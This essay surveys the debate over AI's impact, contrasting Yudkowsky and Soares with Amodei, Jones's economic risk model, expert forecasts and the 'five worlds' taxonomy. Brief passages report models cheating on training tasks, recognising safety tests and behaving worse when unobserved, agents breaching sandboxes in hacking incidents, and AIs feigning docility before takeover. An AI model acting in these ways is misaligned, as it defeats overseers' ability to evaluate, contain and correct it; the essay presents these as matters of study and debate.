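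According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares think losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, partly because developers grow these systems like organisms instead of engineering them like machines. A training process adjusts an enormous collection of numbers until the system behaves well, but nobody can simply read the system's goals from those numbers. The system could behave well throughout training and still pursue a goal its developers never intended. If it were also far more capable than people, it could take the resources they need to live.

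Nobody would get a second attempt at building superintelligence safely. Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contrasts this with losing a spacecraft, which sets engineers back a few years and hundreds of millions of dollars but lets them try again. Soares therefore calls for an international ban on research towards superintelligence in *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction* (2025), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview.

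In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei describes AI of similar power. His "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He doesn't expect it to transform the world in a few days, because experiments on cells take time, data are often scarce, and laws and habits change slowly. For each field, he asks how much faster progress would be if intelligence were plentiful.

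Amodei thinks progress would be much faster in biology. He estimates that roughly one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in the field. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often years later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. If AI made such discoveries ten times as common, medicine could make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. He lists the end of most cancer and a human lifespan of 150 years among the possible results.

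He is less confident about benefits outside the laboratory. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach the poorest countries in the same 5 to 10 years, and calls economic growth of 20% a year in the developing world a "dream scenario". He sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy or peace, because it also improves propaganda and surveillance.

Amodei's essay describes what could happen if everything goes right, and Yudkowsky and Soares could accept much of it. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an essay on their book's website, they call themselves ardent fans of most technology and write that humanity should build superintelligence someday. They disagree with Amodei about how likely things are to go right if companies build it soon.

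### Can developers make AI want the right things?

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei agrees that making an AI model is more like growing something than building it. According to the usual argument for pessimism, which he also restates, developers train a model on many different tasks, and gaining power helps with nearly all of them, so the model learns to seek power in general and eventually takes it from people.

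Amodei thinks this argument is too vague to prove anything. After more than a decade of working with AI, he distrusts neat stories about how a model will generalise from its training. He also thinks the argument wrongly assumes that a model pursues one narrow goal at any cost. He takes Anthropic's research to suggest that models learn many humanlike "personas" from human writing, and that later training mostly selects among these.

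Soares had already mocked a similar reply in a 2023 parable. In it, one engineer doubts that an AI would be single-minded. Another replies that people would look single-minded to a creature that cared only about titanium cubes, because they would fill galaxies with happy civilisations and never use one for cubes. Similarly, an AI with many complicated goals could leave no room for people if none of its goals involved them.

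The parable is a good answer to the view that complicated goals are safe because they are complicated. But Amodei also claims that the goals will be humanlike, and a system that cared about people even slightly might leave them some room to live. The disagreement depends on whether values learned from human writing would stay humanlike in a system far more powerful than any human.

Humanlike personas only partly reassure Amodei, since some humans are paranoid or violent. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, or decide that humanity deserves to die for eating animals. He therefore sees a real risk of misalignment, in which an AI has goals its developers did not intend. But he denies that anyone can show from first principles that misalignment is inevitable or even probable.

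Anthropic's experiments don't settle the matter. In one, researchers told the company's model, Claude, not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, decided that it must be a "bad person", and began to behave destructively in other ways. The researchers solved the problem by telling Claude that cheating was welcome because it would help them understand the training tasks. It is encouraging that such a small change worked, but developers can't easily prepare for problems so strange that they would never think of them.

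Tests before release may also miss these problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of its safety tests as tests. When researchers altered another model's internal workings so that it believed nobody was evaluating it, it behaved worse.

Amodei hopes to find and fix problems along the way through better training, monitoring, and methods for examining a model's internal workings. But he expects hidden problems to be especially likely when AI becomes more powerful than people, because it can then do many new things, including deceiving them. If he is right, experience with weaker models is least informative at that transition, when it matters most. This concession brings him closer to Yudkowsky and Soares than his dismissal of "doomerism" suggests. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, criticises their book for relying on unresolved questions, but confidence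 that developers will succeed also relies on unresolved questions.

### Who would control AI, and who would gain?

Even if developers solved alignment, an obedient AI would give power to whoever it obeyed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, lists takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by AI. It also lists new weapons and unsettled questions about what rights digital beings should have and who should own resources in space.

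Amodei argues that AI could make dictatorships much harder to overthrow. A dictator today needs people to carry out orders, and people sometimes refuse. Autonomous weapons and AI surveillance would remove that limit. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. Someone who trusts the US government less than Amodei does could accept all his claims about the technology and still not want the United States to lead in it.

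Amodei also worries that AI could give small groups who want to kill people the skill to make a biological weapon. Few people have that skill today, and those who do usually have good careers and no wish to kill anyone. He considers the objection that most would-be attackers would lack the patience for months of laboratory work, but thinks it would be foolish to rely on this.

The economic gains could be enormous and still leave many people worse off. Amodei suggests that growth of 10–20% a year may be possible, but he also predicted in 2025 that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. When machines took over farm work, people moved to factories and later to offices. Amodei expects moving to new work to be harder with AI because it matches the general range of human mental abilities, so it will also be good at many of the new jobs.

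Amodei worries that AI could concentrate wealth and weaken democracy, as well as cause poverty. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of US economic output at its height, and Elon Musk's, at roughly $700 billion in January 2026, was already a larger share. Amodei thinks democracy depends partly on the economy needing ordinary people's work. Without that need, they would lose much of their influence over the government. Someone who expected governments to tax and share the new wealth could forecast the same job losses and welcome them as freedom from work.

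The two sides also trust different institutions. Amodei thinks AI companies can learn to build powerful AI safely, with help from laws that start by requiring them to disclose what they find. In his January essay he called the idea of stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody can build superintelligence safely with anything like today's methods, but that governments could agree not to build it.

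Some readers doubt both plans. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, from the University of Texas, agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that psychological pressures are driving developers and governments forward recklessly, but expresses little optimism that anyone can delay superintelligence worldwide until it is safe. Yudkowsky was much gloomier in 2022, when he wrote in an April Fool's Day post, quoted by Kraus, that humanity would not solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard".

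### Better than what?

Yudkowsky and Soares mainly compare AI built soon with AI built later, when people understand it better. On this comparison, waiting only postpones most of the benefits, so a large reduction in risk could easily justify the delay. But if Amodei is right about medicine, many people would die in the meantime from diseases that AI could have cured.

Amodei mainly compares AI built by careful companies in democracies with AI built by someone else. He argues that if one company stopped, others would build powerful AI nearly as fast, and that if every democracy stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. If he is right, most of the danger would exist whatever Anthropic did. Someone who wished that nobody would ever build powerful AI could accept this argument and go to work at Anthropic.

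Every developer can use the same argument to justify its own work, so it should be examined closely. Its strength depends partly on how much caution would shrink a country's lead. Amodei thinks that denying China advanced chips would give democracies a few years' lead, some of which they could spend on building AI more carefully. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety measures would affect the race so little that it is unclear whether they would help or hurt. If so, competition with China is a poor reason to skip them. Amodei has since shifted his position. He called for a slowdown in the autumn of 2026 and proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that November, though he still opposes a general pause.

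The answer changes again when the comparison is with a world that never builds AI. That world would still have today's diseases and risks of war and plague, but would avoid all the dangers described above. Few people in this debate propose never building AI, though many arguments about whether it is "worth it" seem to rely on this comparison.

### Would it be bad if AI replaced people?

Most people would consider human extinction a catastrophe whatever came afterwards, but some prominent technologists are less sure. Yudkowsky and Soares quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who asked whether it would be "so bad" if AI killed everyone, and called it arrogant to think the human form should last forever. They also cite a New York Times report that Google co-founder Larry Page called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over future digital life.

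Yudkowsky and Soares care about the welfare of any mind, including one that runs on a computer and has nothing in common with a human. But they doubt that a superintelligence built in haste would necessarily be conscious. Even if it were, they don't expect it to want a universe full of flourishing minds. They think it would probably use up everything within reach and prevent other civilisations from arising, including ones very different from ours.

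Much of this disagreement is therefore about what the successors would be like. But people would still disagree about values even if the AI that replaced us were certain to be conscious, happy and varied. Yudkowsky and Soares would still object to killing everyone alive today. Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* predicts that smarter beings will eventually replace humanity and describes them as grandchildren, but agrees that sudden extinction shouldn't happen. The disagreement about values is greatest over a gradual replacement that harms nobody. The Mindplex writer would welcome it, while someone who valued the continuation of humanity for its own sake would see it as a loss.

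### How much risk is prosperity worth?

People could agree on every forecast and on whose welfare counts, and still disagree about whether to build AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones uses a simple model to show how. He thinks AI could matter more than electricity or the internet but also be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, according to *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, from SIEPR, his research institute at Stanford.

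In the model, AI makes consumption grow at a rate g, and each year of using it carries a probability δ of ending humanity. Society has to decide how long to use it. Another year makes everyone richer by g, but risks everything they would have enjoyed afterwards. To compare the two, Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Here c is a person's yearly consumption, u(c) is the well-being it brings, and u′(c) is the extra well-being from consuming slightly more. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000, judging by what people pay to reduce their risk of death, and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. Society should use the AI as long as the expected loss, δ × v(c), is smaller than the gain, g. It should stop at the level of consumption c* where

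v(c*) = g/δ

Jones assumes growth of 10% a year and, for illustration, a made-up risk of 1% a year. Then g/δ is 10, and society should use AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. v rises as people get richer because an extra dollar matters less to them while their lives matter at least as much. How fast it rises depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

For a person whose γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, however rich they already are. If today's consumption counts as 1, v equals 6 plus the natural logarithm of consumption, so it reaches 10 only when consumption is about 55 times today's level, which takes 40 years of growth at 10%. At an extinction risk of 1% a year, humanity has about a 67% chance of surviving those 40 years, so this person should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction.

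For another person, γ is 2. Then v is 7 times consumption, minus 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% above today's level. This person should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction, whereas the first person still wants to continue in the eleventh year. They disagree even though they have the same beliefs about how fast AI makes the economy grow and how dangerous it is.

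Facts still matter in the model. If the risk were 2% a year, g/δ would be 5, which is already below 6, so neither person would use the AI at all.

Jones then considers a society that can either continue without AI, with growth of 2% a year and a life expectancy of 100, or adopt AI and immediately face a one-time risk of extinction. The table shows the highest risk worth taking. "Infinite consumption" represents a technological singularity in which AI immediately makes everyone unimaginably rich.

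| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and lives twice as long | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, the well-being that consumption can bring has an upper limit, and people in rich countries are already fairly close to it. Even infinite wealth is therefore worth only a small risk of extinction. Longer life is worth a much larger risk because its value doesn't have that limit, and the years gained directly offset the expected years lost to extinction.

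In Jones's model, giving more weight to future generations makes people more cautious about AI only if AI doesn't lengthen life. With γ at 2, the extra weight lowers the acceptable risk for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also doubles life expectancy, the extra weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because all the future generations would live longer too.

Poor people should also accept more risk than rich people, because extra consumption improves their lives more. By this reasoning, the wealthy people who run AI companies should be among the most cautious, unless they mainly want to live longer.

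The model leaves out several things that could change its results. It treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think extinction is much worse because nobody would be left to recover. Jones also points out that it might be best to delay AI until safety research has lowered the risk. Tom Houlden added this option in *'The AI Dilemma': An Extension for EAs*, and a correction to the code in August 2025 showed that some pause is best in certain cases. Jones has since written a paper on how much to spend on reducing the risk, listed in his slides for *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025).

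### What do forecasters expect from rapid progress?

Jones invented his probabilities, but the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has forecast many of the quantities that such a judgement needs. Its ninth survey, in May and June 2026, asked mainly about harms. The tenth, in June and July, asked about benefits and appeared as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Both asked for forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress by 2030. These are the median expert's answers:

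| Outcome | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| The same, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 (nearly $21 billion in 2025) | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 (about 2.5 million in 2023) | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
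| US life expectancy in 2100 (79 in 2023) | 85 years | 95 years |

Rapid progress makes almost everything in the table more extreme. The expected risk of catastrophe by 2100 is five times as high. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that the median expert attributes about two thirds of that risk to AI if progress is rapid, compared with roughly 30% if it is slow. Rapid progress would also save more than a million lives in 2050 from three diseases alone.

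The panel considers smaller disasters likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, but the median member of the public gave only 35%.

The forecasts about power are also worrying. The Economist Intelligence Unit classes two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert expects that number to stay about the same until 2040, but sees a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will be authoritarian too by then if AI progress is rapid.

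Rapid AI progress should make rich countries richer, but may do much less for poor ones. The median expert expects advanced economies to be growing by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. Developing economies would grow by about 6%, which is roughly their rate in the 2000s and far below the 20% in Amodei's dream scenario. Some forecasters worried that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close off the usual route by which poor countries have developed.

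The panel doesn't expect any of this to make people much more satisfied with their lives. Average life satisfaction worldwide was 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10 in 2025. Most of the median forecasts for 2040 are about 5.5 or 5.6, whether progress is slow or rapid. Forecasters noted that even the financial crisis of 2008 and the pandemic had barely moved the average. Some also expected the wealth to go to a few people, or feared a "crisis in human purpose".

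Optimists and pessimists among the forecasters agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. Many doubted that new drugs would reduce disease much in the near term where poverty and weak health systems keep people from getting treatment. Others thought AI might reduce the poverty itself.

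### Why the forecasts don't give a single verdict

The forecasts in the table can't be combined into an overall benefit or harm without deciding how much a year of life is worth compared with a given risk of catastrophe, which the panel didn't forecast. The panel also didn't compare AI with no AI, or with AI built by a rival country. The medians come from separate questions, so together they may not describe a future that any one expert expects.

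A rough calculation with Jones's model shows how much the verdict depends on such choices. Rapid progress adds 8 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe by 2100. Suppose this is an immediate risk of extinction, and growth rises permanently from 2% to 5% with no change in life expectancy. A person whose γ is 1 would accept a risk of up to about 18% and therefore choose rapid progress, while a person whose γ is 2 would accept only about 3% and refuse it.

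But a catastrophe by the panel's definition could kill as few as a tenth of humanity. In that case, each person's added risk of death would be only 0.8%, and both people would choose rapid progress. The panel did not forecast how many people would die beyond that tenth, though the number could reverse the second person's decision.

Ten more years of life could also reverse it. In a simple example from Jones, a society that values every year of life equally would accept an extinction risk of up to about 10% to raise life expectancy from 85 to 95, even if nobody became richer. Someone who cared only about average life satisfaction would see almost no benefit in the panel's forecasts, and so would have little reason to accept any extra risk.

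## How can the two answers combine, and who holds each combination?

People can expect AI's impact to be large or small, and its net effect to be good or bad. Each of these four basic combinations has prominent supporters. Sorting people into them requires a threshold for "large", and a natural choice is the bar for transformative AI, level 9 on Silver's scale. With that threshold, even an impact as large as electricity's counts as "small".

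### Four positions

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, expects AI's impact to be large and good. In May 2026 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that about three months earlier AI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), or roughly human-level ability at most kinds of thinking (Hale, 2026, *‘We crossed that about 3 months ago’*). His firm's summary, *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026), describes the long-term impact he expects as "overwhelmingly positive". In June, in *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), he argued that the largest effects are still ahead and that many of the biggest barriers are institutional. Narayanan and Kapoor also think institutions will slow AI down, but they expect this to last, whereas Andreessen blames regulation and other policy choices that a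 government could reverse.

His optimism depends heavily on what happens to jobs. In the spring he called stories about AI taking jobs "all fake" and predicted a "massive jobs boom", according to Common Dreams, a news site critical of him. Fortune (2025) reported his fallback argument that even if AI did take people's jobs, prices would collapse, and services that are now expensive would become cheap or free. But cheap services are little help to someone with no income, so this argument works only if people who lose their jobs still have some income.

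Yudkowsky and Soares expect a large impact and a very bad one. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, also fears a very bad outcome. He gave his warning in November in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026). The same month, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in training the most advanced models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *DealBook AGI panel*. Max Hodak, a brain-implant entrepreneur on the same panel, objected that a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". Someone could share Hendrycks's fears and still agree with Hodak, so people's views on a pause don't show which of the four positions they hold.

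Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be a useful, ordinary technology, so they belong with those who think its impact will be small and good. They are a borderline case on both size and benefit. If a large impact began at level 8, the level of electricity, their current views would put them among those who expect a large impact. Their optimism is also conditional, because they warn about particular uses, such as software that predicts who will commit a crime.

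The last combination is an impact that is both small and bad. David Karpf, a professor at George Washington University, doesn't believe OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's promise that the company's AI will "solve all of physics". But in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, from December 2024, he still called generative AI very dangerous, because it doesn't work as advertised. He thinks investors favour versions that cut costs and lower quality, though he doesn't think the technology has to be harmful. Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna take a similar view in their book *The AI Con*.

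| | Mostly good | Mostly bad |
|---|---|---|
| Large impact | Andreessen | Yudkowsky and Soares, Bengio, Hendrycks |
| Small impact | Narayanan and Kapoor | Karpf, Bender and Hanna |

People in the top row sometimes treat the size of AI's effects as settled, which everyone in the bottom row would dispute. For example, *Beyond P(doom)* (2026), an announcement by the Washington think tank CSIS of its conversation with Andreessen, describes whether AI will transform the world as a "settled question" and proposes to discuss who will bear the burden.

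### Where does Yann LeCun belong?

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, is harder to assign to one combination. He shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) describes him as the only one of the three who isn't deeply concerned about AI's risks. He is also one of the harshest critics of language models.

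Yann LeCun told an audience in April that "AI sucks", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He called the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". His main complaint is that almost none of today's AI agents can predict what their actions will do. He wants to build "world models" instead, which predict how a possible action would change the current state of the world, so that a system can compare actions before choosing one.

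LeCun argues that the usual generative methods can't produce a good world model. A language model can learn to predict the next word of a sentence, but no system can predict most of the pixel-level detail in the next frame of a video. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), his company, AMI Labs, trains models to predict an abstract summary of the scene and ignore the rest. He says these models can already recognise physically impossible events in a video.

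He sees enormous potential for AI in materials science and other basic research. But he thinks that, at best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path to human-level intelligence.

So LeCun belongs in the bottom row of the grid if the question is about language models over the next five years, but probably near Andreessen if it is about all AI over several decades. Both men also have money at stake, since Andreessen invests in technology companies and AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion for LeCun's alternative to language models.

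By the autumn, LeCun was allowing exceptions to his low opinion of current systems. At an event in Seoul in October, he said today's AI only reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported this in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (the headline quotes him calling AI's rule over humanity science fiction). Those exceptions matter because software is a large industry and AI companies could use models that are good at software development to speed up their own research.

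LeCun also said in Seoul that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity. This is the kind of reassurance Mowshowitz complains about, because it doesn't apply to the more intelligent systems LeCun hopes to build. LeCun's other arguments do apply to them. He thinks AI will improve gradually in many fields, so no superhuman system can suddenly appear. He also thinks that, with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft. The AI Futures Project would reply that gradual progress can still be too fast to handle. LeCun is nevertheless optimistic about AI's net effect, as well as sceptical about language models.

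LeCun's opinion of this summer's hacking incidents shows how independent the two questions are. He told Forlini that the agents did what their developers had asked and that the "sandboxes" meant to contain them were badly designed. Gebru and Bender also blamed poor security, and they also doubt the companies' claims about their models. But they think the industry is doing serious harm, while LeCun has "zero concerns" about the incidents.

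LeCun does have one large fear. He told the RAISE conference that if people get all their information through a few assistants owned by American or Chinese companies, "this is the end of local culture". Language models could have this effect without ever becoming as intelligent as people. He seems to expect them to affect culture more than "AI sucks" would suggest.

### Five Worlds of AI

In *Five Worlds of AI* (2023), the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak sorted possible futures with a series of questions. They borrowed the idea from Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five worlds we might live in, depending on how hard certain mathematical problems are. We have always lived in one of Impagliazzo's worlds, though we don't yet know which. But the future of AI also depends on what people do, and Aaronson and Barak think humanity could move from one of their worlds to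 another.

The first question is whether AI fizzles. Progress might stall, or the cost of making AI more capable and reliable might rise so fast that people remain the better choice for most jobs. AI would still replace some workers and make others more productive, but it would fall short of today's expectations, as nuclear power fell short of those of the 1950s. LessWrong's *AI-Fizzle* defines a fizzle as an overall effect smaller than that of the industrial or computer revolution.

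If AI doesn't fizzle, Aaronson and Barak's second question is whether civilisation recognisably continues. If civilisation continues, AI does much of the work of human experts at a fraction of the cost but remains a tool. Otherwise, AI improves itself without needing human data or hardware, and acts in the world like a new species. They ask whether the result is good only after this second question.

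| World | Does AI fizzle? | Does civilisation recognisably continue? | Good or bad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | Yes | Not asked | Not asked |
| Futurama | No | Yes | Good: less poverty, and better access to food, health care and education |
| AI-Dystopia | No | Yes | Bad: mass surveillance, lost jobs and a tiny, rich elite |
| Singularia | No | No | Good: AI behaves like a benevolent god and provides unlimited abundance |
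| Paperclipalypse | No | No | Bad: AI causes human extinction, perhaps out of indifference |

The grid would put Futurama and Singularia in the same cell, although life would be very different in each. It would also put someone who fears surveillance together with someone who fears extinction. An early commenter on the essay thought that people who worry about AI can't agree because some are arguing about Futurama and AI-Dystopia, and others about Singularia and Paperclipalypse.

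The order of the questions also lets a person give different answers on different branches. Someone could expect Futurama if AI remains a tool and Paperclipalypse if it doesn't. If asked whether AI will be good or bad, this person would have to say that it depends on how powerful AI becomes.

Aaronson and Barak leave the fizzle world undivided because AI's effects there would be limited "for both good and bad". This is reasonable for describing extremes, but it provides no category for the disagreement between Karpf and people who find today's AI useful. A technology can fall short of expectations and still do a lot of good or harm. Nuclear power never became as important as its early supporters hoped, but people still argue fiercely about whether it is worth having.

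A later set of scenarios from the European think tank CFG does divide this case into good and bad outcomes. In its "Plateau" scenario, progress stalls and smaller, cheaper models spread. In one ending, "A bright winter", slower and more decentralised AI brings trust and wide access. In the other, "Decentralised mayhem", freely available systems lead to cyberattacks and a public backlash.

Aaronson and Barak's worlds also set a lower threshold for large impact than the grid does. They group the information revolution with the industrial one, whereas Silver puts the internet a level below. So Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to resemble electricity, are in the grid's bottom row but could easily be describing Futurama.

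Futurama and AI-Dystopia rest on similar assumptions about the technology. Aaronson and Barak add that some people might call a future Futurama while others call the same future AI-Dystopia. They compare this to present-day civilisation, which has lifted billions of people out of poverty but still contains a great deal of inequality and suffering. People could therefore disagree about which scenario they were living in even if they agreed on every statistic.

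This makes the answer hard to forecast. Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), a question on a public forecasting site, has attracted 245 forecasters. Together they gave Futurama 29.9%, AI-Dystopia 26.3% and Singularia 18.3%. That leaves 25.5% for AI-Fizzle and Paperclipalypse combined, so they gave a fizzle at most about a one-in-four chance. But if AI doesn't fizzle and civilisation recognisably continues, they gave Futurama, the good world, only about a 53% chance. These totals don't show whether most forecasters were unsure or whether confident optimists and pessimists cancelled each other out.

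Some readers objected to how Aaronson and Barak separate Singularia from Paperclipalypse. One cared less about whether humans survive than about whether some kind of being leads a joyful and interesting life. Yudkowsky objected that the dangerous AI need not have a single strange goal. Barak replied that even a very intelligent AI couldn't see far into the future, so it would have reason to preserve humans in case they proved useful. This might save some people from extinction, but it would hardly give them Singularia, because an AI could keep a small human population in reserve and use everything else for its own purposes.

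Events since 2023 have ruled out less than one might expect. Aaronson reacted to the run of mathematical proofs this November with a string of astonished expletives, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI #196*. But the 2023 essay had already listed proving hard theorems among the things AI can do in Futurama. The proofs make it much less likely that AI will stop improving soon. They don't show that it will be affordable and reliable enough for most jobs, which is another way it could fizzle, and they don't help us tell whether the good worlds are more likely than the bad ones.

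### "Fake and sucks" or "real and dangerous"?

Writing in Platformer in December 2024, Casey Newton proposed a simpler division after a conference in Berkeley where he noticed how differently AI's critics inside and outside the industry talked. He associated the outsiders with the view that AI "is fake and sucks" and the insiders with the view that it "is real and dangerous", and he sided with the insiders.

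Newton used "real" to mean that generative AI is a genuine innovation that will probably sustain a large and profitable industry. He pointed to ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, the quarter of a trillion dollars that technology companies planned to spend on infrastructure the next year, and uses such as detecting tuberculosis from a patient's voice. He also concluded that AI will transform human life, potentially quite radically. His evidence supports the first claim much better than the second, because video games also have hundreds of millions of players and sustain a large and profitable industry, but they haven't transformed human life.

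Gary Marcus, whom Newton had made the main representative of the "fake" camp, replied the next day in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*. He called the division a false dichotomy because an overrated system can still be dangerous. A model that can't distinguish fact from falsehood, for example, can still be good at producing propaganda. He also denied thinking that superintelligence might never come. He expects AGI, but not soon and not from language models alone. He would "bet a lot" that their progress was slowing, but he would not bet the human species on it. He thought even a 5% chance that he was wrong was reason enough to start preparing, for instance by negotiating a global treaty. Many people in the "dangerous" camp would welcome such precautions.

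Karpf made a similar objection by describing two ways a technology can go wrong. It can work as intended but have unexpected results when used on a much larger scale, or institutions can come to rely on it before anyone has fixed its flaws. His example of the second is ShotSpotter, a system of microphones sold to American cities to detect gunfire. Early coverage focused on whether police should have such a powerful surveillance tool. In 2024 an audit found that the system wasted New York officers' time, and Karpf argues that its error rates had always been too high. Only the company and its investors would have suffered if the system had failed in a laboratory, but the public suffered because governments believed the marketing. For Karpf, doubt about what AI can do is a reason to worry more about where people use it.

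According to Karpf, Newton defended the division in a follow-up, Platformer's *What I learned from the “AI is fake and sucks” debate*. Other critics were harsher than Karpf, and Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* accused Newton of attacking a straw man.

Benjamin Riley, a self-described AI sceptic, replied in Cognitive Resonance with a list of eight groups and a separate category for Marcus, making the nine that Willison counted. Riley's descriptions make it fairly easy to sort the groups by which question they disagree about, though he didn't do so himself.

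| Riley's group | Main view | What it mostly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive scientists | Language models match patterns well but are weak at reasoning and abstraction | Capability |
| Neuroscientists and linguists | Models can reproduce the surface of language without understanding it | Capability |
| Technical sceptics | It is worth studying how models work and where they fail | Capability |
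| The "Princeton School", including Narayanan and Kapoor | AI is powerful and can be useful, but it won't kill us all | Impact |
| Critics of AI art and literature | Art expresses something essential about being human, and AI may damage it | Net effect |
| The "DAIR wing", named after Gebru's research institute | Companies are using AI to gain power at other people's expense | Net effect |
| Education sceptics | AI will disappoint schools and replace the effort of learning | Both |
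| The "neo-Luddite wing" | The business model is bad, the effect on workers is bad, and AI may soon be on the scrap heap | Both |
| Gary Marcus | Several of the above | Both |

Riley asked whether each of the eight groups believes that AI is fake or that it sucks. He answered no for seven and "kind of" for the neo-Luddites. Newton therefore described a real position, but Riley thinks he mistook one part of the movement for all of it.

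Newton's labels lose information because each one answers both questions at once. If "fake" goes with "sucks" and "real" goes with "dangerous", the labels leave out the view that AI is overrated and dangerous, which Marcus and Karpf hold. They also leave out Andreessen's view that it is real and wonderful. Newton was writing only about critics, but readers who apply his labels to the whole debate will miss optimists like Andreessen. "Sucks" is also ambiguous, since it can mean that a product works badly or that it makes the world worse.

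A longer list of sceptics doesn't solve this. Riley places both LeCun and Bengio next to the movement because each has said that language models are limited, which describes their views on capability fairly well. But Bengio has become one of the best-known people warning of catastrophe, while LeCun thinks such warnings are absurd. Alcolea (2026), in *Yann LeCun, padrino de la IA*, quotes him as saying that blocking an AI because you believe it is dangerous is medieval obscurantism.

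### Positions the grid can't hold

The grid has room for only one answer to each question, and many thoughtful people don't have one. Newton himself expects both great benefits and great harm. Another reader of Aaronson and Barak's essay wanted to add a world in which civilisation changes quickly and dramatically, but with such a complicated mixture of good and bad that the overall verdict is a matter of opinion. A mixed verdict like this isn't the same as expecting AI to make little difference, because curing one person's cancer doesn't restore the career that another person lost to AI.

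Expectations about size can also be mixed. Belshaw, in *The world is rarely as neat as any scenario*, expects AI to transform some industries quickly and take decades to reach others. Someone who works in software and someone who works in a town hall could therefore put AI in different rows, even if both describe their own surroundings accurately.

Other people's answers depend on the time frame. Marcus expects little from language models but a great deal from whatever eventually replaces them. A person could expect AI to destroy jobs in the 2030s and make everyone rich by the 2060s, or expect decades of useful tools followed by disaster. In Aaronson and Barak's Paperclipalypse scenario, the AI systems may pretend to be docile tools, like those in their Futurama scenario, until they are ready to act. If that is possible, years of good results wouldn't show that the optimists were right.

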